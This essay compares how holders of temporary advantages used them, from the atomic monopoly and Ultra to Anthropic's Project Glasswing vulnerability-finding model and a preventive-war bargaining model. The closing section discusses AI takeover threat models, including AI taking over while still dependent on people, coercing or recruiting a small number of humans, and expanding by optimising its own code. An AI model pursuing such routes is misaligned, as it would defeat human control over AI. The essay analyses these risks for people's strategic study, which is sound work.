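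The policy is hardest to defend in Ukraine and Georgia. In April 2008 NATO declared that both would become members, but gave no date and no protection in the meantime. The declaration confirmed Russian fears but did not deter Russia, which invaded Georgia four months later. People who think enlargement went too far and people who think it stopped too soon can both object to it. By 2008 Russia had paid its debts and was rebuilding its army, and the United States had less freedom to act than when Poland asked to join.

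## Project Glasswing and the head start for software defenders in 2026

The Nunn-Lugar program was a race to secure weapons before anyone could steal or sell them. In April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic announced a similar race in software, called Project Glasswing. The company's new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was better than all but the most skilled people at finding security flaws, the mistakes in code that let attackers steal data or take over computers. Anthropic expected other companies to build such models soon. It kept this one from the public and gave about fifty organizations access so that they could fix their software first.

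Few holders of an advantage have said so openly that it would not last and how they planned to use it. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's launch statement of April 7, reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. Developers had already fixed both.

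Anthropic wanted to give defenders "a durable advantage". This would be a form of lock-in, because once developers fix a flaw and users install the patch, nobody can use that flaw against them, even with a better model.

### How soon others caught up

The launch statement warned that AI could advance substantially within a few months, while securing the world's software might take years, but it gave no date for the end of the head start. On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

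OpenAI already had a comparable model. On April 30, 23 days after Project Glasswing's launch, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4 percent on expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6 percent. The next-best model scored 52.4 percent. Willison (2026) pointed out that GPT-5.5, unlike Mythos Preview, was already generally available. Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, added that a smaller, cheaper model did just as well with more help from its user.

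Anthropic kept a lead on longer tests. In May AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. The newer version also completed a second simulation that no model had finished before. Anthropic's monopoly had lasted about three weeks after the announcement, and the size of its remaining lead was uncertain.

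The date when attackers would get such a model without controls mattered more to defenders. OpenAI and Anthropic can monitor how people use their models and cut off customers who misuse them, but developers of *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, cannot. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months in 2025. AISI described this gap as time for defenders to prepare.

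The same delay would have brought an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. But AISI cautioned that its results could not predict whether open-weight developers would match so large a jump. The early evidence was mixed. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint British and American test of Kimi K3, a new Chinese model. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, neither Kimi K3 nor GLM-5.2, another leading Chinese model, completed any of 41 difficult tasks, while the leading American models completed 20.

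A few weeks later the gap looked smaller. On August 14 the Chinese company Z.ai said it would delay publishing GLM-5.3 for two weeks to strengthen the model's safety controls, because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) described Chinese open-weight models as closing in on American ones. The joint government test is better evidence than Z.ai's statement, since the company had a commercial reason to advertise its model's abilities, but the test covered older models.

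Anthropic's forecast of 6 to 12 months is hard to judge because it did not specify how many companies counted as "many other companies." If anything, it was probably too long, like most American forecasts of when the Soviet Union would have its first atomic bomb. A commentary published by RUSI, a British defense think tank, had treated Mythos Preview as one example of a kind of model that was likely to spread, not as a single system that anyone could contain.

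### More flaws than people could repair

Anthropic's update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that by May 22 the partners had found more than ten thousand flaws they rated high-severity or critical. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had helped it find in a previous version. Anthropic did not say how many of the partners' more than ten thousand flaws had been fixed.

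It gave more detail about open-source software, which volunteers often maintain and whose code anyone can read and reuse. The model can list a possible flaw in this code without help, but people have to do most of what follows. One of six outside security firms, or occasionally Anthropic, reproduces the flaw, judges how serious it is, checks that nobody has already fixed it and writes a report. The program's maintainers then design, test and release a repair, known as a *patch*, which users still have to install.

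A project that can repair ten flaws a month will not repair more just because someone reports a hundred. As of May 22, Anthropic had reported 1,596 open-source flaws and knew of 97 patches, according to the company's count quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). Anthropic (2026) gives the same counts for November 2.

| Open-source findings | May 22 | November 2 |
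|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known patches | 97 | 629 |
| Patches as a share of reports | 6 percent | 12 percent |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the number without one tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Over those 164 days, Anthropic's count of reported flaws grew by about 21 a day and its count of patches by about three. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog even if no new reports arrived. The real backlog is probably smaller, since some reports are mistaken, some describe flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix, and Anthropic does not notice every patch.

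In May, Anthropic attributed the low number of patches partly to most reports being recent. By November, this explanation was much weaker, because those reports were well past the 90 days that security researchers usually give developers before publishing a flaw. Even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws among the 1,596 reported by May, about 60 percent of those flaws would still have had no known patch after more than five months. Some may have dropped out of the count, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says the company later removed duplicates and withdrawn findings, but it does not suggest that these removals explain most of the gap.

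Anthropic's other explanation was that maintainers were overloaded. They were already receiving a flood of poor AI-written reports, and some asked the company to slow down. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Anthropic also had trouble keeping up with its own findings. By November the outside firms had confirmed 6,009, but maintainers had received reports on only 1,862 of these. Anthropic had sent another 3,225 reports without an outside check, sometimes because maintainers preferred to check the findings themselves.

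Companies that fixed their own code were much faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security to business customers, they used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws, over twenty times as many as open-source maintainers were known to have patched by then. Anthropic did not say how serious these flaws were. Claude Security ran on Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model that had scored 48.6 percent on AISI's expert tasks, well below Mythos Preview, so having staff who could change the code seems to have mattered more than having the best model.

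The repair work therefore limited how much defenders could gain from the lead. Another three months of exclusive access would mostly have produced a longer list of flaws to fix. The United States had a similar problem in 1947, when it had nuclear material for many more bombs than it had the parts and trained people to assemble. Anthropic's launch budget had also favored finding flaws, which was becoming easy. It included up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Partners could also use the credits to write patches, and in June the company said it would gradually shift its support toward reporting flaws, fixing them and installing the repairs.

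### What outsiders could check

Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Anthropic's published figures about five months after the launch. The dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, but the detailed list behind it showed only 202 as fixed. More entries on the list were withdrawn or duplicates than were fixed. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on security flaws, and thinks AI tools are very useful for finding them.

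Claude also seems to have rated flaws as more serious than people did. Among the flaws for which Garrity could compare ratings, Claude rated 91.5 percent as high-severity or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. By May, the outside firms had reviewed 1,752 open-source flaws that Claude had put in those two categories, and they agreed with its rating for 62 percent. As of both May and November, the firms had confirmed that more than 90 percent of the flaws they reviewed were real, although that figure includes flaws that others had already reported and flaws that maintainers would not fix. Nobody outside the project can tell whether the partners' total of ten thousand should be reduced similarly.

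Schneier was more suspicious in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, calling the project "a fantastic PR move" and objecting that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details. He also denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. AISI's scores support that denial for the period after GPT-5.5 appeared, but not for the first three weeks.

Anthropic had good reason to withhold details, because describing a flaw before users have installed the patch would help attackers. It published a digital fingerprint of each finding instead. Once it releases the details, anyone can check them against the fingerprint to confirm that the company has not rewritten them since. A match can show that Anthropic knew about a flaw by a certain date, but not that the flaw was important.

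### Who got the head start

Glasswing's first partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase. *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (Carvão, 2026) called the invitation-only release a departure from how companies had previously released their leading models. No public body chose the partners. A hospital or water company outside the group might benefit when Microsoft fixed a product it used, but could not scan its own systems with the model.

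Anthropic also stood to gain from the project, which brought it publicity and close relationships with large customers. Those customers would pay for the model once their free credits ran out, and Anthropic could sell Claude Security to customers outside the project.

Anthropic argued that a general release would have been worse, since no developer had safeguards that could reliably keep such a model from helping attackers. If only some organizations could have access, it made sense to start with those whose software the most people relied on. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, including providers of power, water and health care. It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. It admitted that hundreds of thousands of organizations and individuals would probably need such tools. At the launch, it had suggested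 that an independent body might eventually run this kind of work.

These are good reasons for limiting access, but they do not show that Anthropic should have decided who got it. The company had little time to set up anything else, and its choice of widely used software was sensible. But an outside body that was not selling the model could have chosen on the same grounds.

By June Anthropic was offering the public a new model, Fable 5, with safeguards against misuse for hacking. On June 12 the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5, treating access to a model as an export, much as it had once treated encryption. Anthropic complied by shutting off both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials seemed to believe someone had found a way around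 the safeguards. The company replied that the method had turned up only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set by law.

The government lifted the restrictions on June 30. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a fragile truce. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that officials had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. In October, Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a larger program, which it still ran itself. The program had three levels of access, and any security team could apply.

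### The attacks that followed

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had told organizations in May to prepare for a "patch wave", a surge of urgent software updates, according to *UK NCSC Warns of AI-Driven Surge in Software Vulnerability Exploitation* (OECD, 2026). The wave came before any comparable rise in attacks. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in late September that software makers were issuing patches at record rates. The NCSC said in early November that large companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, had patched more than a thousand in a month. These numbers include fixes unrelated to Glasswing.

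On November 24, the NCSC announced that attacks using AI had risen markedly since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining automated hacking tools with cheap open-weight models, or with access to closed models that they bought from illegal resellers. The timing fits AISI's estimate of when open-weight models might catch up, but these attackers did not need anything as good as Mythos Preview. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses the attackers used were new and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks.

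Glasswing was mainly meant to find unknown flaws. It could do little for an organization that had left an old access key lying around or had not installed last year's patch. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC's annual review found that even hackers linked to governments often used flaws for which a patch already existed.

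The rise in attacks therefore does not show that Glasswing failed. The shortage of attacks on previously unknown flaws does not show that it worked either, because nobody knows how many attacks the repairs prevented. Garrity's comparison found that developers had patched 18 of the flaws on Anthropic's list before the company reported them, so other people were finding some of the same flaws independently. Attackers might have found some of them too, which would make the repairs worth having, but the comparison does not show how many attacks would have followed.

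The NCSC expects defenders to keep a structural advantage in the long run because they control the systems they protect and can change them. David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, thinks AI will help attackers more in the short term, since automated defenses are not yet mature enough to rely on. On December 1 the agency published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models had just solved AISI's hardest hacking test, in which the testers had planted no flaw to find, and that the NCSC was now urging organizations to install patches within hours.

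## Why governments use or waste a temporary advantage

General Groves thought the atomic monopoly might last twenty years, but it lasted four. Anthropic warned from the start that its lead in finding software flaws would be short. Seven months later, only 12 percent of the open-source flaws it had reported had a known patch, so a good forecast was evidently not enough to get most of them fixed quickly. The table compares the nine cases.

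| Case | Advantage | Expected and actual length | What the holder could have done | What it did | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic monopoly | The only atomic bombs | Mostly 5 to 20 years; lasted 4 | War, threats, a faster buildup | Kept the bombs in reserve | A large lead, and a habit of not using the bomb |
| Baruch Plan | A monopoly to trade | Up to 20 years; the talks failed within months | An earlier or more generous offer | Offered to give up its bombs last | No agreement |
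| Postwar institutions | Half of world manufacturing, most of the gold | No agreed forecast; shrank over decades | Dominate, withdraw or write rules | Wrote rules, gave aid, joined an alliance | The institutions, without the gold promise |
| Missile gap years | An American lead that looked like a Soviet one | In 1961, expected to start closing in late 1962 | A first strike, pressure over Berlin | Studied a strike, kept building | Bigger arsenals, better intelligence |
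| Space | Soviet rockets, American spy satellites | No set date; the Soviets had useful satellites by 1963 | Bluff, spy, put bombs in orbit | Bluffed (Soviets), spied (Americans) | Accepted overflight, no nuclear weapons in orbit |
| Ultra | Reading German ciphers | Might have ended any day; lasted until 1945, with gaps | Use every message or save the secret | Used it behind cover stories | A lead in codebreaking |
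| Cryptography | Nearly all the expertise | No firm date; about 30 years | Publish, suppress or weaken ciphers | Rigged machines, pressed researchers, limited exports | Decades of intelligence, then strong public encryption |
| After the Soviet collapse | Military dominance, leverage over Russia | 3 or 4 decades; the leverage lasted about 15 years | Secure weapons, give more aid, settle Europe's security | Paid to scrap weapons, enlarged NATO | Destroyed missiles, a larger NATO, broken promises to Ukraine |
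| Glasswing | The best model for finding flaws | 6 to 12 months; a rival appeared in 3 weeks | Release it, sell it or arm defenders first | Gave selected defenders access | Some repairs and a long backlog |

No holder in the table started a war to protect its advantage. Most gained something from the advantage but also passed up options available at the time. There are six likely explanations, and several can apply to the same case.

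### Weak advantages and wrong forecasts

Some advantages were weaker than they looked. In 1947 the US atomic monopoly consisted of 13 unassembled bombs, and in 1941 the British knew from Ultra how Germany would attack Crete but lacked the forces to hold it. Even a real military advantage can disappear once other countries react. Van Evera finds that a surprise attack usually turns neutral states against the attacker and rouses the victim's public, as Pearl Harbor did, and that these reactions usually cancel the military gain.

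Weakness does not explain why the United States did not use its advantage in 1961, when its lead in missiles was much larger than most Americans believed. Weakness also explains less than it seems to about why the country did not use its advantage in 1947, because it had material for more than 50 bombs but had not built them.

A government can also waste an advantage if it wrongly expects to stay ahead for decades, because it then has little reason to hurry. But in 1946 the Joint Chiefs of Staff advised against hurrying even though they expected the American lead to fade.

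Expecting an advantage to end soon can do harm by rushing a government's decisions. In the autumn of 1941, two members of Japan's cabinet asked for one more day to think before deciding on war. Tojo wanted a decision within two days, even if they had to meet all night. As far as Van Evera can tell, Japan's top policy group never seriously discussed whether Japan could win.

He contrasts this with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. For the first three days, most of President Kennedy's advisers found the case for bombing the Soviet missiles compelling. The idea of a naval quarantine, which Kennedy adopted, took shape only on the fourth day. If the missiles had been nearly ready to use on the second day, Kennedy might have ordered the attack.

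### Secrecy and the capacity to act

Secrecy kept some leaders, including Truman, from knowing what they had. Van Evera describes a similar failure in Russia in July 1914, when ministers approved a partial mobilization against Austria without knowing that their army could not carry one out. They found out when the quartermaster-general returned from a trip, after the first preparations for war had begun.

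But better information would not always have led governments to use an advantage more. If Truman had known how few bombs the United States had in 1946, he would have had even less reason to threaten anyone. Groves knew more than any other forecaster, but his forecasts were among the worst. Ultra would have been worthless without secrecy, and the few people who knew about it used it well.

Some holders of an advantage also lacked the people or procedures to act on it in time. Britain had this problem with its first decrypts in 1940, and so did Anthropic when its model found software flaws faster than open-source volunteers could repair them.

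Governments missed peaceful opportunities more often because they lacked capacity than for any other reason in the table. But they could often have built that capacity earlier. Truman's government let the bomb assembly teams break up, whereas Eisenhower's kept paying for Corona through a long run of failures. A lack of capacity sometimes results from an earlier decision that the advantage was not urgent.

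### Conscience, politics and cost

Many Americans in the 1940s believed their country should not strike first. Schweller, in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992), argued that no democracy had ever started a preventive war. Levy considers this too strong, but he thinks democracies may well be more constrained than other states. He cites the strategist Bernard Brodie, who thought politicians rarely risk everything now for a speculative gain far in the future. A president who starts a war bears the political consequences himself, but a successor may have to deal with the results of waiting.

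Levy also gives reasons for doubt. American attitudes toward preventive war have varied over time, and psychological research suggests that people take bigger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain. A leader who sees the country declining may therefore be more willing to gamble than Brodie thought. Domestic politics can also push a government to act, as the missile gap did. It is hard to tell how much conscience mattered in the 1940s, because no president ever had the chance to fight a preventive war that looked likely to bring few losses.

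The likely losses from war best explain why none of the holders attacked, but they do not explain why the holders also neglected measures that required little sacrifice. A later date for making the pound convertible, for example, would have cost the United States little. The prospect of heavy losses also does not always prevent war, since Japan attacked a country with about ten times its industrial power. A government has to compare the losses it expects from war with those it expects from waiting, and a simple model shows how that comparison works.

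### When no bargain can prevent a war

War destroys things that both sides could have kept, so there should always be some settlement that both prefer to fighting. Fearon's *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995) gives two main reasons why rational governments might still fail to reach one. They may have private information about their strength or resolve and a reason to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to commit to keeping the bargain. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) restates Fearon's model of preventive war, which is about the inability to commit.

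Suppose two countries divide a prize worth 1 each period, such as the income from a disputed territory. A gain in the next period is worth b times the same gain now, so holding the whole prize forever is worth 1/(1 − b). The declining side would win a war today with probability p, but from the next period on, with probability only p − d. The winner keeps the prize forever, and war costs the declining side c1 and the rising side c2.

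By fighting now, the declining side can expect

p/(1 − b) − c1

If it waits, the most it can get in this period is the whole prize, 1. In the next period the rising side could fight and expect (1 − p + d)/(1 − b) − c2, so it will not accept less than that. This leaves the declining side with at most

1/(1 − b) − [(1 − p + d)/(1 − b) − c2] = (p − d)/(1 − b) + c2

The best peace it can hope for, seen from today, is therefore worth

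1 + b[(p − d)/(1 − b) + c2]

No peaceful bargain holds if fighting is worth more than this:

p/(1 − b) − c1 > 1 + b(p − d)/(1 − b) + b·c2

Because p/(1 − b) − bp/(1 − b) is just p, the condition simplifies to

bd/(1 − b) > (1 − p) + c1 + b·c2

The left side is what the declining state loses because its chances get worse. The right side is what it gives up by fighting now, including both states' costs of war. The rising state's cost counts because that state would have accepted a smaller share later to avoid it.

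If b = 0.9, p = 0.8, d = 0.3 and each side's cost is 0.5, the left side is 0.27/0.1 = 2.7. This exceeds the right side, which is 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.45 = 1.15, so war follows. Fighting is worth 7.5 to the declining side, while the best possible peace is worth 5.95. The other rows of the table show this example with part of it changed.

| Situation | Left side | Right side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 2.7 | 1.15 | War |
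| War costs the declining side 5 | 2.7 | 5.65 | Peace |
| The chance of winning falls by only 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.15 | Peace |
| Leaders care less about the future (b = 0.5) | 0.3 | 0.95 | Peace |
| The chance of winning is only 0.1 and falls to zero | 0.9 | 1.85 | Peace |

In the first row, the two countries would save a total of 1 by not fighting, but the rising side cannot commit to giving up enough of the future prize to keep the peace. Powell's general rule is that bargaining fails when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides would save by keeping the peace. He shows that the same rule covers wars in which striking first gives a large advantage, and disputes over sources of power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967.

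### Restraint before 1949

Nobody can put exact numbers on these quantities for 1947, but the evidence shows whether most of them favored war or peace. The cost of war was very high, because the Soviet army could probably have overrun much of Western Europe. In the first example, peace holds if war costs the declining side more than 2.05, about a fifth of the value of the whole future prize.

The chance of winning was also low if winning meant controlling the Soviet Union or permanently preventing a Soviet bomb. That chance cannot fall by more than its starting value, so a low p also limits d. In the last row of the table, the declining side's chance of winning falls to zero, and it still has no reason to fight.

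American officials also did not expect to become the weaker side soon. Levy points out in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987) that a very large lead over a weak but growing rival can reduce the motive for preventive war, because the rival is not yet a threat. By this reasoning, the mistaken forecasts that made using the monopoly seem less urgent also made war less likely.

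The years from 1952 to 1954 are a harder test of the model. The United States had plenty of bombs and knew its lead was shrinking, but it did not attack. Van Evera counts this as a failed prediction of his own theory that windows cause war. He explains that American leaders expected the Soviet Union to catch up with them but not overtake them. They also thought war would be costly and their allies would disapprove, and Soviet policy had softened after Stalin's death. The United States did become more willing to risk war in Berlin, Korea and Indochina, so the window seems to have affected its policy without leading it to attack.

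### What the model leaves out

Powell's model assumes that both sides know their chances of winning a war and what they would lose by fighting it. He leaves out uncertainty on purpose, to show that war can happen without it. But in 1947 even the president's planners were guessing at the number of bombs.

The model also treats each country as a single decision-maker. Powell describes another version in which a country has two factions, and the one in power is more likely to stay there if it fights and wins. That faction may choose a war that makes no sense for the country as a whole, because the other faction cannot promise to compensate it for losing office.

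Keeping the peace costs nothing in the simple model, but deterring a rival can require large forces for decades. In 1953, when Eisenhower raised with his secretary of state the idea of starting a war, he feared that paying for deterrence indefinitely would drive the country either to war or into "some form of dictatorial government". Powell shows that a state may attack solely because getting rid of the threat looks cheaper than guarding against it forever.

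The model also reduces power to one number. Levy notes that Japan in 1941 feared running out of resources, while Germany in 1914 feared the Russian army. New allies might have helped Germany, but Japan would not necessarily have gained oil from new allies of its own.

Leaders may not calculate this way. In *Paradigm Shift*, Lake and Wan (2025) call doubts about leaders' rationality the major challenge to the bargaining theory of war. Tierney (2024) describes one way judgment can fail. Leaders who decide war is certain may stop looking for ways to avoid it, and if they also think they have a temporary military edge, they may start it themselves.

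The model includes only two outcomes, war or a bargain. Its most important omission for these nine cases is actions that are neither, such as photographing missile bases, rigging cipher machines and patching software. The model can help explain why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union, but not why the country let the Hanford reactors deteriorate.

### How often states attack through windows

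Van Evera describes the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow's article *Windows of opportunity: Do states jump through them?* (1984) as somewhat skeptical of the danger such windows pose. In later work with Janice Gross Stein, Lebow argued that case studies show states using force mainly out of need rather than to seize an opportunity. Levy objected that the cases in the 1984 article mostly involved a favorable balance of power, not a fear of decline. They may therefore be of little use for understanding preventive war.

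Van Evera gives windows much more weight. He found preventive motives in most of the wars he surveyed and thinks perhaps ten of them would not have started without a window, real or imagined. He also quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's conclusion that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Van Evera counts few preventive wars as successes, among them Japan's attack on Russia in 1904 and Israel's on Egypt in 1967.

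This disagreement is smaller than it looks, because a government that fears it will soon be helpless is acting from need even if it also sees an opportunity, as Japan's did in 1941. But Lebow has since moved further from Van Evera. In *The Past and Future of War*, he uses a data set of wars since 1648 to argue that great and rising powers have rarely fought mainly for security, and far more often for standing.

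Levy's position is between the two. He considers fear of decline a common contributing cause of war but knows of no case in which it was enough by itself. States often choose not to attack while they still have the advantage, as the United States did when the Soviet Union and then China built atomic bombs. He also cites Richard Betts's judgment that the likelihood of preventive war has been "close to zero" for most of the nuclear age.

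None of these findings gives the share of windows that end in an attack. Measuring it would require counting the windows that passed without one as well as those that led to war, and Van Evera did not try because collecting the data would have taken a massive effort. The closest figure in his book is Dan Reiter's count, which classes only three of 67 wars since 1815 as pre-emptive, but it covers a different motive and includes only wars that happened. The evidence supports the modest conclusion that fear of decline has helped cause several major wars, but that states in decline usually do something else.

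### The limits of nine cases

The nine cases cannot supply the missing rate either. They are all well known and well documented, so they overrepresent open societies, dramatic events and secrets old enough to publish. Except for the Soviet lead in rockets, every advantage belonged to the United States or Britain, or to a company or agency from one of those countries. A sample that included Japan in 1941 or Germany in 1914 would make governments look much more willing to attack.

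The cases are also not independent. The first two concern the same monopoly, the codebreakers of the 1940s built the agencies that later tried to hold back public cryptography, and most of the others belong to the same rivalry with Moscow. The cases leave out temporary advantages that nobody noticed. Lake and Wan describe how a similar problem misled earlier researchers on war. Most studies looked only at wars that had occurred, and scholars saw how rare war is only after they included all the pairs of countries that could have fought.

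Nine cases are still enough to show that a temporary lead can leave something lasting behind, because a single success proves it. They can also show which explanations fail in some of them, but not how often a government in the same position would succeed.

### What the successful conversions had in common

The clearest successes were the Marshall Plan and the trade rules that developed around it, the acceptance of spy satellites, and the removal of Soviet weapons. In each case, the other side consented. European governments wanted dollars, the Soviet Union wanted to use its own satellites, and Kazakhstan wanted to be rid of its forgotten uranium. By contrast, Stalin never wanted foreign inspectors, and few people wanted a telephone whose encryption key was held by the American government.

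Consent that comes only from weakness is not worth much, as the United States found when Britain stopped converting pounds in 1947.

Both sides also kept benefiting. The uranium trade served both Russia and American power companies, and it lasted its full twenty years. But the promise to exchange dollars for gold became increasingly expensive for the United States, which abandoned it in 1971 and kept the trade rules that still suited it.

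The most durable results were also hard to reverse. Russia could break its promise to respect Ukraine's borders, but it could not reuse a demolished silo. Van Evera writes that when power is shifting, agreements are easy only if they freeze the two sides' relative strength. He thinks diplomacy can rarely do this because it does not control the forces behind most shifts, such as economic growth. But an agreement may be able to limit one dangerous part of the change. In the model, a physical change that reduced the drop in the declining side's chances from 0.3 to 0.1 would lead to peace instead of war.

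Small steps make such agreements easier. Powell describes another model of Fearon's in which two countries bargain over territory that also makes its owner stronger. If each concession shifts the balance of power only slightly, they never fight, but if one concession shifts it enough, bargaining can break down. The Nunn-Lugar program worked in small steps, while the survey at the start of the Baruch Plan would have been a very large step for the Soviet Union.

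These conditions may only identify the easy cases, in which the other side consented because it was giving up so little. Russia might have scrapped many of its missiles without American money, and bombs in orbit were a poor investment even before the treaty banned them. The holder of the advantage may therefore deserve less credit, but the results could still be valuable. Although Russia lost almost nothing when the forgotten uranium left Kazakhstan, another buyer might have made bombs from it.

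Governments did not need the other side's consent to use an advantage while it lasted. Ultra and the rigged Crypto AG machines produced intelligence for years, but only while the targets kept using the weak ciphers.

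## How far the cases apply to AI that still depends on people

In the nine cases, people were on both sides. Some researchers now describe a temporary advantage that people hold over AI systems, which run on chips and electricity that people supply. While AI systems depend on that supply, people could in principle cut off one that threatened them. The nine cases can help judge how much this advantage is worth, but an AI system is an unusual rival because people build it, sell it and want more of it.

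### Self-sufficient AI

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) describes the point at which the advantage would end. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI testing organization METR, published the post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She defines *self-sufficient AI* as AI systems that, with their factories, power plants and robots, could keep making copies of themselves if every human suddenly died. They would have to maintain their power supply and buildings. To grow, they would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build data centers to hold them. The time before that point is the *period of AI dependence*.

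The definition of self-sufficiency requires AI systems to actually do the work, not just be able to do it. An AI that could operate a power plant would not be self-sufficient if people still ran the plant. Cotra expects the delay between AI being able to do the work and doing it to be short, because AI companies and chipmakers will race to automate their own work once they can. She also thinks dependence on people does not rule out a catastrophe, because AI systems could take over the world while still needing people for some physical tasks.

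In a later Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra defines three milestones of increasing strength by what would happen in a field if people stopped working in it. The last column gives her rough guesses for AI research in 2026.

| Milestone | What it means | When AI research might reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Machines alone make some progress, however slow | Within a couple of years, or already |
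| Parity | Losing the machines would slow the work more than losing the people | About two years after adequacy |
| Supremacy | The work would go faster without people | Within a year after parity |

AI has reached supremacy in chess, since a person can add nothing to a good program. In farming, tractors have multiplied what people can grow but would grow nothing without people. Cotra applies the same milestones to AI production, which includes chip factories and power plants. AI becomes self-sufficient roughly when it reaches adequacy in production.

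Another measure of dependence is the number of people AI systems need. Cotra guesses that this number is now in the tens of millions. She thinks it matters a great deal whether it falls to a million or to a thousand, because an AI might coerce or recruit a thousand people.

### Ten years or fifty

*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

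They disagree more about robots than about software. Lee expects that once a humanoid robot works, it will take another 10 to 20 years to make a hundred million or a billion cheap, reliable ones. Six years before the debate, he reported on a company whose delivery robots seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere. A human hand is also hard to copy, and a robot whose elbow motor wears out every week is not worth buying. Lee thinks companies will automate 95 to 99 percent of many jobs and hire people for the rest.

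He adds that much of what chip workers know is not written down. If they all disappeared and left their machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error. She thinks robots are held back more by their brains than by their bodies. She also says a very capable AI might not need robots if it could design tiny machines that reproduce somewhat like bacteria.

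Factory output does not yet settle the matter. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* finds that production of humanoid robots is growing faster than that of many products at a similar stage, but from very small numbers. Most buyers want the robots for research or marketing, since the machines can do little useful work.

Lee's reasoning resembles General Groves's forecast of the Soviet bomb. Groves was largely right about the industrial obstacles but did not expect Stalin to spend so heavily to overcome them. AI companies, too, have strong reasons to spend heavily on making more chips, unlike the makers of delivery robots. But one bad forecast does not show that engineers are usually too cautious, and Lee's own examples are machines that spread slowly. A government would be unwise to rely on more than ten years, or to assume it has only ten.

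### The argument from dependence

The hopeful case for this period has four premises, and it fails if any of them is false.

1. People hold something that AI systems need.
2. People can withhold it at a cost they can bear.
3. People know this and can act together.
4. People can use this leverage to get safety that lasts after AI systems no longer need them.

The uranium monopoly of the 1940s is a useful comparison for judging whether people control something that AI needs. That monopoly probably slowed the Soviet project, but prospectors then found more uranium. The supply of AI chips is harder to get around. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* points out that only a few companies can design them and only a few factories can make them, all in the United States, China or countries under their influence. AI still depends on people for now, but less than it might seem. An AI might first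 grow by making its own code more efficient, as Cotra notes, so that more copies fit on the chips it already has. It would also need only some people to cooperate.

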